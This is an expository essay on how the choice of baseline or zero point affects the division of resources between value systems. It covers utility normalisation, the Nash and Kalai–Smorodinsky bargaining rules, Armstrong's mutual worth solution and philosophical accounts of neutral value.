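# Choosing the zero point and baseline outcome when comparing value systems

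## What a zero point is and why a division of resources may need one

A baseline is the outcome from which someone counts gains and losses. People argue about baselines when several value systems have a claim on the same resources. A value system here means a moral view or set of goals that ranks outcomes and specifies how much better one is than another. The value systems may belong to different groups of people, or they may be rival moral theories that one person is undecided between. The resources may be a charity's budget or the galaxies that a future civilisation could reach.

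People with different values can sometimes divide resources so that each side gets nearly everything it wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people who disagree about ethics could still reach a good future through trade, imagines a majority who would be content with a fairly common-sense utopia and a minority of total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other accessible galaxies. Agreement is harder when both sides care about the same galaxies. Forethought notes that the result of any bargaining is sensitive to the distribution of power and to what would happen without an agreement.

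Each party reports value in its own numbers, which creates a difficulty even before bargaining starts. If one party values a developed galaxy at 5 and the other values it at −3, nobody can yet conclude that developing it is worth 2 on balance, because whether the sum means anything depends on how the parties arrived at their numbers.

### How choices between gambles yield numbers

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that such numbers expressed anything beyond an order. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the scores 3, 2 and 1 record that ranking no better than 100, 0 and −8. In 1926 Frank Ramsey found a way to measure more than an order by looking at choices between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the method step by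 step.

We can measure a drinker's preferences by first assigning milk a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1. Any two outcomes would do, as long as the better one gets the higher number. To place coffee on this scale, we offer the drinker a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that yields tea with some probability and milk otherwise, and adjust the probability until they are indifferent. If that happens at a one-in-five chance of tea, coffee has utility 1/5, which is the lottery's average utility. We can use similar lotteries to place drinks that are better than tea or worse than milk. If the drinker is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of champagne or milk, champagne has utility 2, since half of 2 is 1. If they are indifferent between milk for certain and an even chance of tea or seawater, seawater has utility −1. The minus sign means only that seawater ranks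 below milk, which we arbitrarily assigned 0.

The method works only if the drinker's preferences meet certain conditions. The drinker must be able to compare any two options, and the preferences must not run in circles. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing the same third outcome into two options, with the same probability, must not reverse their order. Only the final probabilities may matter, however many stages the lottery has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions has a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Not every moral view meets them. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat moral theories as if they were bargainers, and they acknowledge that their model cannot include theories whose rankings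 run in circles or that judge a gamble by its worst result.

The two free choices have a simple form. If *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* any number at all. Take a lottery that yields outcome A with probability *p* and outcome B otherwise. Its average on the new scale is

*p*(*au*(A) + *b*) + (1 − *p*)(*au*(B) + *b*) = *a*[*pu*(A) + (1 − *p*)*u*(B)] + *b*.

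Because the probabilities in each lottery add up to one, the constant *b* shifts every lottery's expected utility by the same amount. The differences between options are all multiplied by the same positive factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

When adding a constant to a utility function, it is easy to overlook an unlisted outcome that was implicitly set to zero. An online post, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate (worth 4) beats vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both raises vanilla to 7 and chocolate to 12, and since half of 12 is 6, the preference seems to flip. The mistake is leaving the gamble's other outcome, no ice cream, at zero. It should also rise by 4, which makes the gamble worth 8, so it still beats vanilla.

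Temperature scales have the same two free choices, the size of a degree (the unit) and the point where the count starts (the zero). Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both. 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°, so whether one is "twice as hot" as the other depends on the scale. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C on both scales. Comparisons of utility differences also stay the same when the scale changes.

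### What normalisation settles

We can't tell from Alice's and Bob's choices between drinks whether her preference for coffee over tea is stronger than his for beer over vodka. A normalisation is a rule that sets the units of different utility functions so that we can add or compare them.

Range normalisation rescales each function so that the distance from the worst option to the best is the same for all. It ignores the options in between, so a moral theory that sorts nearly every act into "permissible" and "forbidden" ends up with outsized influence. Variance normalisation instead equalises the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean, so the middling options count too. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively favours variance normalisation because it comes closest to giving an equal say to theories in which one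 has equal confidence.

According to a footnote in the same paper, differences between options need to be comparable across theories, but absolute levels do not. That is enough for choosing the option with the largest total utility, because adding 50 to one party's utility for every option raises every total by 50 and leaves the same option on top.

But a sum also ignores what each party could have had without the deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how agents too far apart to communicate might still cooperate, gives an example in which two players each choose between two actions. If each does what is best for itself, both get 0. If only player 1 makes a concession, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. The two remaining combinations yield (−3, −1) and (−4, 2). Both players' utilities have the same variance, so variance normalisation doesn't change their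 relative size. The sum is largest when only player 1 concedes, but player 1 would do better to stay out of that deal and get 0.

The paper concludes that rational players would refuse such a compromise, and that one should choose the compromise outcome directly instead of trusting a normalisation to produce it. That seems right for parties who can walk away, but less clearly right for moral theories that one person is weighing. Walking away is not an option there, and the person might reasonably accept that one theory loses a little so that another gains a lot. Anyone who thinks a compromise must benefit every party needs a baseline for measuring the benefit, and choosing a unit does not provide one.

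### What a zero can stand for

Writers use "zero" in several senses, and switching between them causes much confusion. In the least demanding sense, zero is a point from which to measure amounts, as milk was above and as the freezing point of water is on the Celsius scale. Choosing such a point commits nobody to anything, and one can move it at will.

A zero point can also be a disagreement point, a forecast of what follows if the parties do not agree. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), the paper that founded the modern theory of bargaining, uses zero this way. Nash assigns zero utility for both parties to "the anticipation of no cooperation between the bargainers". In his example, Bill owns five items whose utilities to him add up to 12, and Jack owns four whose utilities to him add up to 6. Those utilities are measured from owning nothing, but gains from the bargain are measured from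 12 for Bill and 6 for Jack, because that is what they keep if they never trade. Nash notes that this fixes the zero and leaves the unit free, so choosing a disagreement point is separate from choosing a normalisation.

For Bill and Jack, what would happen without an agreement is a matter of fact. Where the bargaining is a metaphor, as it is for moral theories, there may be nothing to forecast. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that no empirical fact obviously settles what would happen if two theories failed to agree. They therefore choose whichever disagreement point makes the resulting theory of moral uncertainty satisfactory. This is reasonable, but the disagreement point is then stipulated rather than forecast, and the stipulation needs its own defence.

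Finally, a zero can mark an outcome as neutral in value, with better outcomes good and worse ones bad. Width has an absolute zero. An electron has no width, and this means more than that nothing is narrower. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, thinks goodness has no such zero. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse, and once we have identified this obvious standard of comparison, there is nothing further to discover.

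Broome argues that even an empty life, the most intuitive candidate for an absolute zero, may not be neutral. Such a life contains none of the things that make lives better or worse, but one can still ask whether it would have been better if nobody had lived it. A person might plausibly answer yes, and would then surely call the empty life bad. If Broome is right, anyone who calls an outcome neutral must say what they are comparing it with. Even if he is wrong, a utility function alone cannot show which outcomes are neutral, because adding any constant to it leaves the preferences it represents unchanged.

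### Weights and the Pareto frontier

Parties may also have different weights. For a person torn between moral theories, the natural weight is credence, their degree of belief in each theory. For groups, it might be population or power. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares compromise with a winner-take-all fight, where a value system's weight is in effect its probability of winning. These weights can differ widely, since a view with many adherents may have few resources.

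Weights are easy to confuse with units because, in a weighted sum, doubling all of one party's numbers has the same effect as doubling its weight. A weight in such a sum therefore means little until someone has normalised the units, and no choice of weights or units fixes a zero point.

A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi supports the use of weighted sums. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes the result for a compromise that has its own utility function and never ranks one option below another when every party finds the first at least as good. Such a compromise is equivalent to some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

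The same paper gives an example of what a compromise can and cannot achieve. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goal gives her one unit of utility. Bob's goal has diminishing returns. If one person spends *s* units on it, Bob gets √(2*s*) units of utility, and the two people's contributions add. If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If Alice instead spends 2 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3 on hers, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4, so both are better off. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no change can help one person without hurting the other.

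The frontier is a whole curve of outcomes, though. If each of them spends only half a unit on Bob's goal, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2. That outcome is also on the frontier, because it wastes nothing, yet Bob would have had 3.2 on his own. Ruling out waste narrows the options to the curve, but choosing a point on it requires some further consideration.

### A hundred galaxies

A simple example isolates the problem of choosing a zero point. Suppose there are 100 equal galaxies, and a civilisation uses *x* of them and leaves the rest untouched. Two views about this use have equal weight. On the expansionist view, the world is better when more resources are put to the view's preferred use, and utility is *x*. On the non-use view, using the resources makes the world worse, whoever uses them, perhaps because settlement might spread suffering, and utility is −*x*.

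The two functions already have comparable units. Each has a range of 100 from worst to best, and their variances are equal for any probability distribution over *x*, so neither normalisation changes the numbers. Gambles add no information either, because on both views a coin toss between using every galaxy and using none has the same utility as using 50 for certain.

The Pareto frontier doesn't narrow the choice either. Each additional galaxy used is worth +1 on one view and −1 on the other, so every value of *x* from 0 to 100 lies on the frontier. Center on Long-Term Risk expects gains from trade when two sets of values "are not complete polar opposites of each other", but these two views are polar opposites.

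The choice of zero is still open. The non-use view can be written as −*x*, which counts each galaxy used as a loss, or as 100 − *x*, which counts each galaxy spared as a success. The ranking and the unit are the same, but the zero moves from the untouched universe to the fully used one. The expansionist view can likewise be written as *x* − 100, which counts each unused galaxy as a loss.

A single person can hold several of these zeros at once without contradiction. Someone with the non-use view might measure outcomes by the number of galaxies spared, which puts the zero of the scale at *x* = 100. They might also expect the civilisation to use 60 galaxies if talks broke down (*x* = 60) and regard the untouched universe as neutral in value (*x* = 0). But a rule such as Nash's divides the galaxies using each side's gains over a baseline, so someone has to choose which of the three zeros is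 the baseline. Depending on that choice, the number of galaxies in use can be anywhere from none to all 100.

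## Which division rules depend on the zero point

The simplest way to combine value systems is to normalise their units, multiply each utility by its party's weight, and choose the outcome with the largest total. This rule gives the same answer wherever the parties put their zeros. Rules that use each party's gains over a baseline generally depend on where that baseline is set, some far more than others.

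### Why the zero drops out of a sum

Let two parties have utility functions *u* and *v*, with weights *p* and 1 − *p*. We divide each function by a measure of its spread, *s* for *u* and *t* for *v*. This measure can be the range from worst to best or the standard deviation.

Now add a constant *b* to every value of *u* and a constant *c* to every value of *v*. The best and worst options rise together, so the range stays the same. Every option rises together with the mean, so the standard deviation stays the same too. The weighted sum for an outcome *x* becomes

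*p*(*u*(*x*) + *b*)/*s* + (1 − *p*)(*v*(*x*) + *c*)/*t*

= [*pu*(*x*)/*s* + (1 − *p*)*v*(*x*)/*t*] + [*pb*/*s* + (1 − *p*)*c*/*t*].

The second bracket does not contain *x*, so it shifts every outcome's total by the same amount and does not change which outcome wins. The same argument works for any spread computed from differences between utilities, such as the average gap between two options, which *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also considers. People usually describe range normalisation as setting the worst option to 0 and the best to 1, but *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a 2018 post on combining moral theories, points out that only the distance between those two values matters once we add the functions up.

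A rule can ignore the zero and still depend heavily on one particular outcome. In the hundred-galaxies example, the expansionist view has utility *x* and the non-use view −*x*. Suppose it also becomes possible to fill the galaxies with deliberate cruelty, which the non-use view rates at −300 and the expansionist view at 0. The non-use view's range grows from 100 to 300, so each spared galaxy counts a third as much as before, and at equal weights the sum favours using all 100. This happens even if nobody intends to choose the cruel option. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises a similar worry, that a scale based on the worst outcome may invite extortion.

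### Scaling by the distance from a baseline

The zero point matters again if we divide by the distance from a baseline to the party's best outcome instead of by the range. If *M* is the party's best available utility and *d* is its utility at the baseline, the rescaled function is (*u* − *d*)/(*M* − *d*). The *d* in the numerator cancels when we compare sums, as before, but the choice of baseline still affects the size of the unit through the *d* in the denominator.

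Suppose both views measure from an outcome in which the civilisation uses *k* galaxies. The expansionist view could then gain at most 100 − *k*, and the non-use view at most *k*. With equal weights, using one more galaxy adds 1/(100 − *k*) to the total and subtracts 1/*k*. At *k* = 51 the addition is larger, so the rule recommends using every galaxy, whereas at *k* = 49 it recommends using none.

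Some normalisations contain an implicit baseline of this kind. One of them equalises the distance from the average option to the best. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* favours it, on the grounds that an agent's job is to move the world from a random result to the best one. But the average depends on how we list the options, and the post acknowledges that adding a duplicate of an existing option can change it. Suppose most of the options involve heavy use, so that the average is 80 galaxies. The best option is then 20 galaxies above the average for the expansionist view and 80 below it for the non-use view. Equalising these distances makes each galaxy count four times as much for the expansionist view, so the sum is highest when we use every galaxy.

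### The Nash solution

Nash's rule multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point. With weights, it chooses the outcome that maximises

(*u* − *d1*)^*p* × (*v* − *d2*)^(1 − *p*),

where *d1* and *d2* are the parties' utilities at the disagreement point. It considers only outcomes that leave neither party below that point.

Because this is a product, the units don't matter. Doubling every value of *u*, including *d1*, multiplies the product by 2^*p* for every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to *u* also changes nothing, because it cancels when we subtract *d1*. Nash's rule therefore depends only on which outcome, or pair of utilities, we take as the disagreement point, and not on how a party writes its numbers down.

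*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists four conditions that only the unweighted Nash solution satisfies. The rule must not select an outcome if another would make every party better off. Its result must not depend on the parties' choice of units and zeros, and swapping the parties' names must only swap their payoffs. Finally, removing unselected options must not change the result, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Without the condition about names, the parties can have different weights. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that splitting a moral theory into two identical copies, and dividing its weight between them, leaves the weighted solution unchanged because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

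They also give two reasons why the disagreement point matters. An agreement is a candidate only if it leaves no party below that point, and a party that would gain little from agreement bargains from a stronger position.

Both effects show up when two parties share one unit of a resource and value it linearly, meaning that each additional bit is worth as much as the last. The first party receives *x* and the second 1 − *x*. Without agreement they would have *d1* and *d2*, which together come to no more than 1. The logarithm of the Nash product is

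*p* log(*x* − *d1*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x* − *d2*),

and it is largest where its slope is zero:

*p*/(*x* − *d1*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x* − *d2*).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *x* gives

*x* = *d1* + *p*(1 − *d1* − *d2*).

The first party keeps what it would have had without a deal and takes a fraction *p* of the surplus, which is what remains after both parties have received their disagreement amounts, *d*. With equal weights, *p* = 0.5. If neither party would get anything without a deal, *d* = (0, 0) and each gets 0.5. If the first party could have secured 0.4 by itself, *d* = (0.4, 0) and its share is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

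The weight only affects how the surplus is divided. A party with a weight of 0.1 gets a tenth of the resource when *d* = (0, 0), but 0.46 when it would get 0.4 without a deal and the other party would get nothing. If the disagreement amounts are 0.4 and 0.6, there is no surplus, and the first party gets 0.4 whatever its weight. The disagreement point may therefore matter more than how much weight each value system gets, even when people mostly argue about the weights.

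### The galaxies again

For the hundred galaxies with equal weights, the rule maximises (*x* − *dE*)(−*x* − *dN*), where *dE* and *dN* are the disagreement utilities of the expansionist and non-use views. Setting the slope to zero gives

*x* = (*dE* − *dN*)/2.

The lowest number of galaxies in use that would be acceptable under the expansionist view is *dE*, and the highest under the non-use view is −*dN*. The formula picks the midpoint, or the nearest possible number if the midpoint falls below 0 or above 100. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the general result for two theories and two basic options that can be mixed by lottery. They extend the line of available outcomes as far as would be acceptable under both theories, solve the problem on the longer line, and then take the closest available point.

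If both views measure from the same outcome, with *k* galaxies in use, then *dE* = *k* and *dN* = −*k*, and Nash's rule just returns the baseline, *k*. Any other number would be worse than the baseline according to one of the views. So a baseline of an untouched universe leads to no galaxies being used, a forecast of 60 leads to 60, and a fully used universe leads to 100.

A disagreement point that is bad for both views leaves more room for compromise. If the baseline assigns each view the value of its own worst outcome, then *dE* = 0 and *dN* = −100, and the civilisation uses 50 galaxies. No single outcome is the worst for both views, so this baseline could not actually happen.

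The baseline usually matters less when returns diminish. In section one's example, where Bob's goal has diminishing returns, Alice would get 10 alone and Bob about 3.2. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* measures gains from these outcomes and finds that, under Nash's rule, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3.15 on hers, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. If we measure both parties' gains from zero, each spends 2.5 units on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 10 and Bob about 4.5. Alice loses her whole gain from cooperating, but neither party's result changes by more than about a sixth. The swings in the galaxy example are extreme because its frontier is a straight line, where the parties have no mutual gains to find.

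### Equal proportions and the smallest gain

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, starts from the same disagreement point and also considers the best each party could hope for. It chooses the point on the Pareto frontier where all parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(*u* − *d1*)/(*M1* − *d1*) = (*v* − *d2*)/(*M2* − *d2*).

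*M1* and *M2* are the parties' best utilities among all feasible outcomes. Like Nash's rule, this rule needs a baseline but no outside comparison of units, since any change of unit cancels in the fractions. When the two parties split one unit and *d* = (0.4, 0), the first could gain at most 0.6 and the second at most 1. Giving each the same fraction of its maximum gain leaves the first party with 0.625, less than the 0.7 it gets from Nash's rule. If we count as possible only those gains that leave the other party no worse off than its baseline, each could gain at most 0.6, and the first party again gets 0.7. The baseline can thus affect the result in two ways, by setting the point from which we measure gains and by limiting which gains we count as possible.

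Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule like that it gives more to a party with better prospects. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* questions this reason for favoring the rule and gives a case in which two of three players have the same goal. The players must divide one unit of surplus between the shared goal and the third player's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule splits it evenly between the two goals, as if the pair were one player, while Nash's rule gives two thirds to the shared goal. This seems a real advantage of Nash's rule for groups of people, but it is less clear for moral theories, because the same theory can often be described as one view or as several, and the weights should account for that.

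Maximin, also called the egalitarian rule, makes the smallest utility as large as possible, so it needs both a zero and a unit. Without a stated baseline, even the harmless constants from section one change its answer. If we write the two views about galaxies as *x* and −*x*, the smaller number is greatest at *x* = 0. If we write the same views as *x* and 100 − *x*, it is greatest at *x* = 50, and if we write them as *x* − 100 and 100 − *x*, it is greatest at *x* = 100. Subtracting a disagreement utility from each function removes this arbitrariness but requires choosing the disagreement point.

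The table gives the first party's share of one unit under each rule, with linear values and equal weights.

| Rule | Needs a baseline | Needs comparable units | Share when *d* = (0, 0) | Share when *d* = (0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, scaled by range or variance | No | Yes, set by the spread | All tie | All tie |
| Sum, scaled by best minus baseline | Yes | Yes, set by the baseline | All tie | 1 |
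| Nash | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Maximin of gains | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Different division rules can select different outcomes in the same game. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) describes a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Maximizing the sum of payoffs selects B, while maximizing the smaller payoff selects S. Nash's rule, with getting nothing as the baseline, selects a fair coin toss between the two, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The product of these averages is 4.5, compared with 4 for either B or S alone.

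Changing only what happens without a deal can change what Nash's rule recommends. If the second player could get 1 alone, the rule always recommends S. If instead the first player could get 2 alone, it always recommends B. Maximising the sum selects B in every case. Such disagreements between rules matter in practice. When Stastny and colleagues trained software agents separately on different rules and then let them play games of this kind, the agents cooperated much less successfully than agents trained on the same rule.

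### Probabilities, zeros and scales

To see what each rule requires, we can also imagine a chooser who doesn't know which party they will be. The description of their problem omits the probability of being each party and the zero and scale of each party's utility function.

Maximizing expected utility requires the probabilities and the scales, but not the zero points, which only add a constant, as the proof above shows. Maximin, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, requires the zero points and the scales, but not the probabilities. A badly chosen scale can distort either rule. Multiplying one party's numbers by a million makes expected-utility maximization benefit almost no one else, while dividing that party's positive numbers by a million makes maximin devote nearly everything to raising them.

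The scales are harder to justify than the probabilities or the zeros. Credences or population shares can supply the probabilities, and one can at least look for a default state of the world to set the zeros.

If the probabilities and zeros are in place, however, we can choose the scales so that both choosers want the same outcome. Call the Nash solution N, using the probabilities as weights and the zeros as the disagreement point, and assume that some outcome gives every party a gain. Rescale each utility function so that the party's gain at N is exactly 1. This doesn't move N, because Nash's rule ignores units. Now take any other outcome, with gains *g* and *h* on the new scales, and consider a lottery that yields it with a tiny probability *e* and N otherwise. Compared with N, the lottery changes the logarithm of the Nash product by approximately

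*e*[*p*(*g* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(*h* − 1)].

This can't be positive, since N has the largest product. So *pg* + (1 − *p*)*h* is at most 1, and no outcome has a higher expected utility than N. No outcome can give both parties more than 1, since its expected utility would then exceed 1. N therefore also has the highest minimum.

Suppose the parties share one unit, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and zeros at (0, 0). Nash's rule gives them 0.75 and 0.25; call this division N. If the first party receives *x*, their utilities on the new scales are *x*/0.75 and (1 − *x*)/0.25, and maximin selects *x* = 0.75. The expected utility is 0.75 × *x*/0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − *x*)/0.25, which equals 1 for every *x*. A chooser who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between N and every other division, and needs maximin to choose among them.

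This is a good argument for Nash's rule when nobody can defend a scale, but it doesn't help us find the zero points. It also assumes that some outcome benefits everyone, and there is no such outcome for the two views about galaxies if we measure both from the same state of the universe.

### Armstrong's mutual worth solution

Some people want to keep the sum of utilities but still account for what each party contributes. *Gains from trade* (Armstrong, 2013) introduces the problem with a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that owns at most one leaf. If we normalise their utilities without regard to power, a large part of the galaxy's production will go to the slug, and the republic would never agree to that.

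Armstrong suggests that the parties are really trading influence over each other's decisions. Each party therefore assigns 0 to the default, where there is no deal, and 1 to the outcome in which it controls all of the other's decisions. Then they add the two functions and choose the outcome with the largest sum. He calls this the mutual worth solution. It is the sum scaled by best minus baseline, but Armstrong gives a reason for the scaling. The republic could gain only a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, but the rule counts each gain as one unit, so it gives the republic's preferences enormous weight relative to the slug's.

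The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the same two reference points but requires equal gains on the new scale. The mutual worth solution always has a total gain at least as large on that scale. Armstrong argues that someone who doesn't know whom they will meet, and who is equally likely to be on either side of a deal, should prefer the larger total. He accepts that one party may sometimes do worse than the default. For example, an outcome worth 1/2 to one party and −1/4 to the other beats the default because its sum is positive. But no party can lose more than it could theoretically have gained.

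In a comment under the post, Wei Dai objects that the rule gives strange results when both parties value resources linearly. Suppose Alice starts with 0.51 of a resource and Carol with 0.49. Alice could gain at most 0.49 and Carol 0.51, so each unit of the resource adds slightly more to the sum if Alice gets it, and the sum is largest when she has everything. If the starting amounts were reversed, Carol would get everything.

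Another commenter adds that such a rule can make gifts unwelcome. Before the deal, someone offers Alice an extra 0.01 on condition that Carol receives 0.05. Both would be richer, Alice with 0.52 and Carol with 0.54, but Carol would now be ahead and would get everything, so Alice should refuse.

Dai also gives an example without a lead. Alice and Bob each own one unit. Alice's utility is linear, while Bob values anything beyond his first unit a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. Bob can therefore gain only 0.1 in utility, so the rule multiplies his utilities by ten. He ends up with 1.9 of the two units because he cares less about additional resources than Alice does.

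In his reply, Armstrong concedes the calculation about Alice and Carol. With linear values, he says, the possible outcomes form a straight line, and maximising any sum along a straight line almost always leads to one of its ends. He doesn't think this is a reason to prefer the middle, because utilities already include a party's attitude to risk, so a chance of winning or losing a lot is no worse than a moderate result with the same average. He also expects straight stretches of the frontier to be short in practice, because most people have diminishing returns.

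One commenter points out a weakness in the averaging argument. The rule rescales a party's utility differently against different opponents, so one can't simply average the rescaled numbers. For example, if Alice has an even chance of meeting someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing, she either loses everything or gains very little. Armstrong replies that he was assuming complete ignorance about one's opponents, and grants that Alice would prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in this case.

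People who divide galaxies once and have some idea of the other side's strength are closer to Alice's position than to complete ignorance. Some of them may also value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. The straight stretches would then be long, and a small error in estimating who is ahead at the baseline could decide who gets the galaxies.

### What it costs to do without a baseline

Armstrong's point about straight lines applies to the sum that ignores the zero as well. With range normalisation and weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the total for the hundred galaxies is

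0.51*x*/100 − 0.49*x*/100 = 0.0002*x*,

which is largest at *x* = 100. Reverse the weights and it is largest at 0. At exactly equal weights every number of galaxies ties, and the rule has no recommendation at all. Nash's rule, with each view's worst outcome as its disagreement utility, would move from 51 galaxies to 49. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that the Nash solution changes continuously with the available outcomes and the disagreement point, so small mistakes about either have small effects. A sum of linear values offers no such protection against small mistakes about weights.

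One could defend the extreme result if the weights are credences and the units are comparable, because using all the galaxies then has the higher expected value, however slight the difference. But 49 per cent of a population would be unlikely to accept it if they could have kept some galaxies out of use by refusing to join.

Maximising a sum also doesn't guarantee that any particular party gains, as the two-player example in section one showed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* rejects the mutual worth solution for the same reason. It adds that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum, so maximising a sum is not in itself a reason to prefer a rule. The hard part is finding weights that leave everyone better off, which is usually done by choosing an acceptable outcome first and then working out which weights would have produced it.

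Armstrong mentions a simpler repair, maximising the sum only over outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline. Suppose two parties with linear values divide one unit, have weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and would get 0.4 and 0.3 without a deal. Maximising the unrestricted sum gives the first party everything. Maximising the restricted sum gives it 0.7 and leaves the second with 0.3. The first party still takes the entire surplus, and the baseline now determines the split, although it doesn't affect which split maximises the unrestricted sum.

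## The empty universe as a natural zero

An outcome that was neutral in itself, and not only by comparison with another, would be an attractive baseline because nobody could accuse anyone of picking it to suit themselves. The usual candidate is an empty universe. The argument is that whatever makes an outcome good or bad is something that exists in it, such as a pleasure, a pain or a friendship, and an empty universe contains nothing of the kind. Its value is therefore zero, and any outcome better than it is good and any outcome worse than it is bad.

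### Missing goods and empty galaxies

An empty universe can have a value of zero even if it seems tragic that it lacks the billions of happy lives it could have held. Broome discusses a similar worry about death. The philosopher Thomas Nagel saw an asymmetry between life, which is good because of what it contains, and death, which is bad only as a loss. Broome replies that there is no asymmetry. Death is bad because it is worse than living on, and it is worse because of the same things that make life good. A loss can also be bad without being felt. If a computer glitch stops you from ever hearing about a lottery prize, you are worse off even though you never have a bad experience. By the same reasoning, the tragedy of the empty universe is how far it falls short of a full one, and giving it a negative value as well would count that loss twice.

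This answer supports the claim that value comes from what exists, but it makes neutrality harder to understand. Broome says we can judge whether it is good that someone lives a certain life by stepping outside the ranking of lives and comparing a world that includes the life with one that doesn't. We can't step outside a ranking of whole universes in this way, so it is unclear what the word "neutral" would add to a list of the universes that are better and worse than the empty one.

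An empty universe contains nothing good or bad by definition, but people with different values would call different universes empty. To someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, a hundred galaxies of rock and gas are empty. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, mentions environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives from which it might be best to keep most of the accessible cosmos as a nature preserve. To someone who values untouched nature for its own sake, the hundred galaxies are valuable, and only a universe without galaxies would be empty.

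These two motives fit the two ways of writing the non-use view in section one, −*x* and 100 − *x*. Someone who objects to using galaxies because settlement spreads suffering counts a used galaxy as −1 and an untouched one as 0. Someone who objects because settlement destroys something precious counts an untouched galaxy as 1 and a used one as 0. We can't tell which motive someone has from any choice among the hundred galaxies. We would have to ask about something outside the example, such as whether it would be good for another barren galaxy to exist.

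### From "nothing of value" to "value zero"

Having no value may differ from having a value of zero. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, illustrates this with a hedonist who measures the value of a pleasure by multiplying its intensity by its duration. If Smith has a pleasure of intensity 10 and duration 5, its value is 50. But the fact that Smith has a pleasure of intensity 10 has no value on this theory, not even zero, because it does not specify a duration. The example shows that a theory of value can fail to assign any value to something, although an empty universe is not missing a detail in this way.

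*Detaching Betterness From Value* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 2023) discusses Wlodek Rabinowicz's distinction between strict and weak neutrality. Something is strictly neutral if we ought to be indifferent to it, and weakly neutral if we are not required to favour it, disfavour it or be indifferent to it. Only strict neutrality would give everyone the same zero. If the empty universe is weakly neutral, one person may welcome it and another may deplore it without either being mistaken.

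Rønnow-Rasmussen also explores whether one thing can be better than another when neither has any value. Suppose the status quo has no value and we think any change would be an improvement unless it led to something bad. A change might then lead to something better than the status quo but not good. Rønnow-Rasmussen doesn't claim to settle the matter, but if such cases are possible, even being better than the empty universe does not imply being good.

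### Defining neutral in terms of better

Philosophers have also tried to find the zero using only the relation "better than", without any theory of what is valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes two attempts. In 1919 Albert Brogan defined a good state of affairs as one that is better than its negation. In 1966 Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa called a state indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation, and good if it is better than some indifferent state. According to Zimmerman, they called a state neutral if it has the same value as some indifferent state.

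These definitions can conflict. To a hedonist, "nobody is in pain" is better than its negation, "somebody is in pain", so it is good by Brogan's definition. Chisholm and Sosa instead compare it with something indifferent, such as "there are stones", since a hedonist doesn't care whether there are stones. If "nobody is in pain" has the same value as "there are stones", it is neutral by their definition.

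Zimmerman points out that Chisholm and Sosa's definitions allow for there being no indifferent states, in which case nothing would be good, bad or neutral. He is willing to assume that there is at least one. But in the original scheme, this assumption makes every state good, bad or neutral, which rules out states without value, such as Smith's pleasure of unstated duration. Zimmerman therefore revises the scheme so that a state has value only if it is better or worse than something.

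All indifferent states must also have the same value. Otherwise a state could be better than one of them and worse than another, which would make it both good and bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) shows how this follows in the system of the logician Sören Halldén, who assumed that if *p* is better than *q*, then not-*q* is better than not-*p*. If *p* and *q* are both indifferent and *p* is better than *q*, then not-*q* is better than not-*p*. But an indifferent state is as good as its negation, so *q* is also better than *p*, which is a contradiction.

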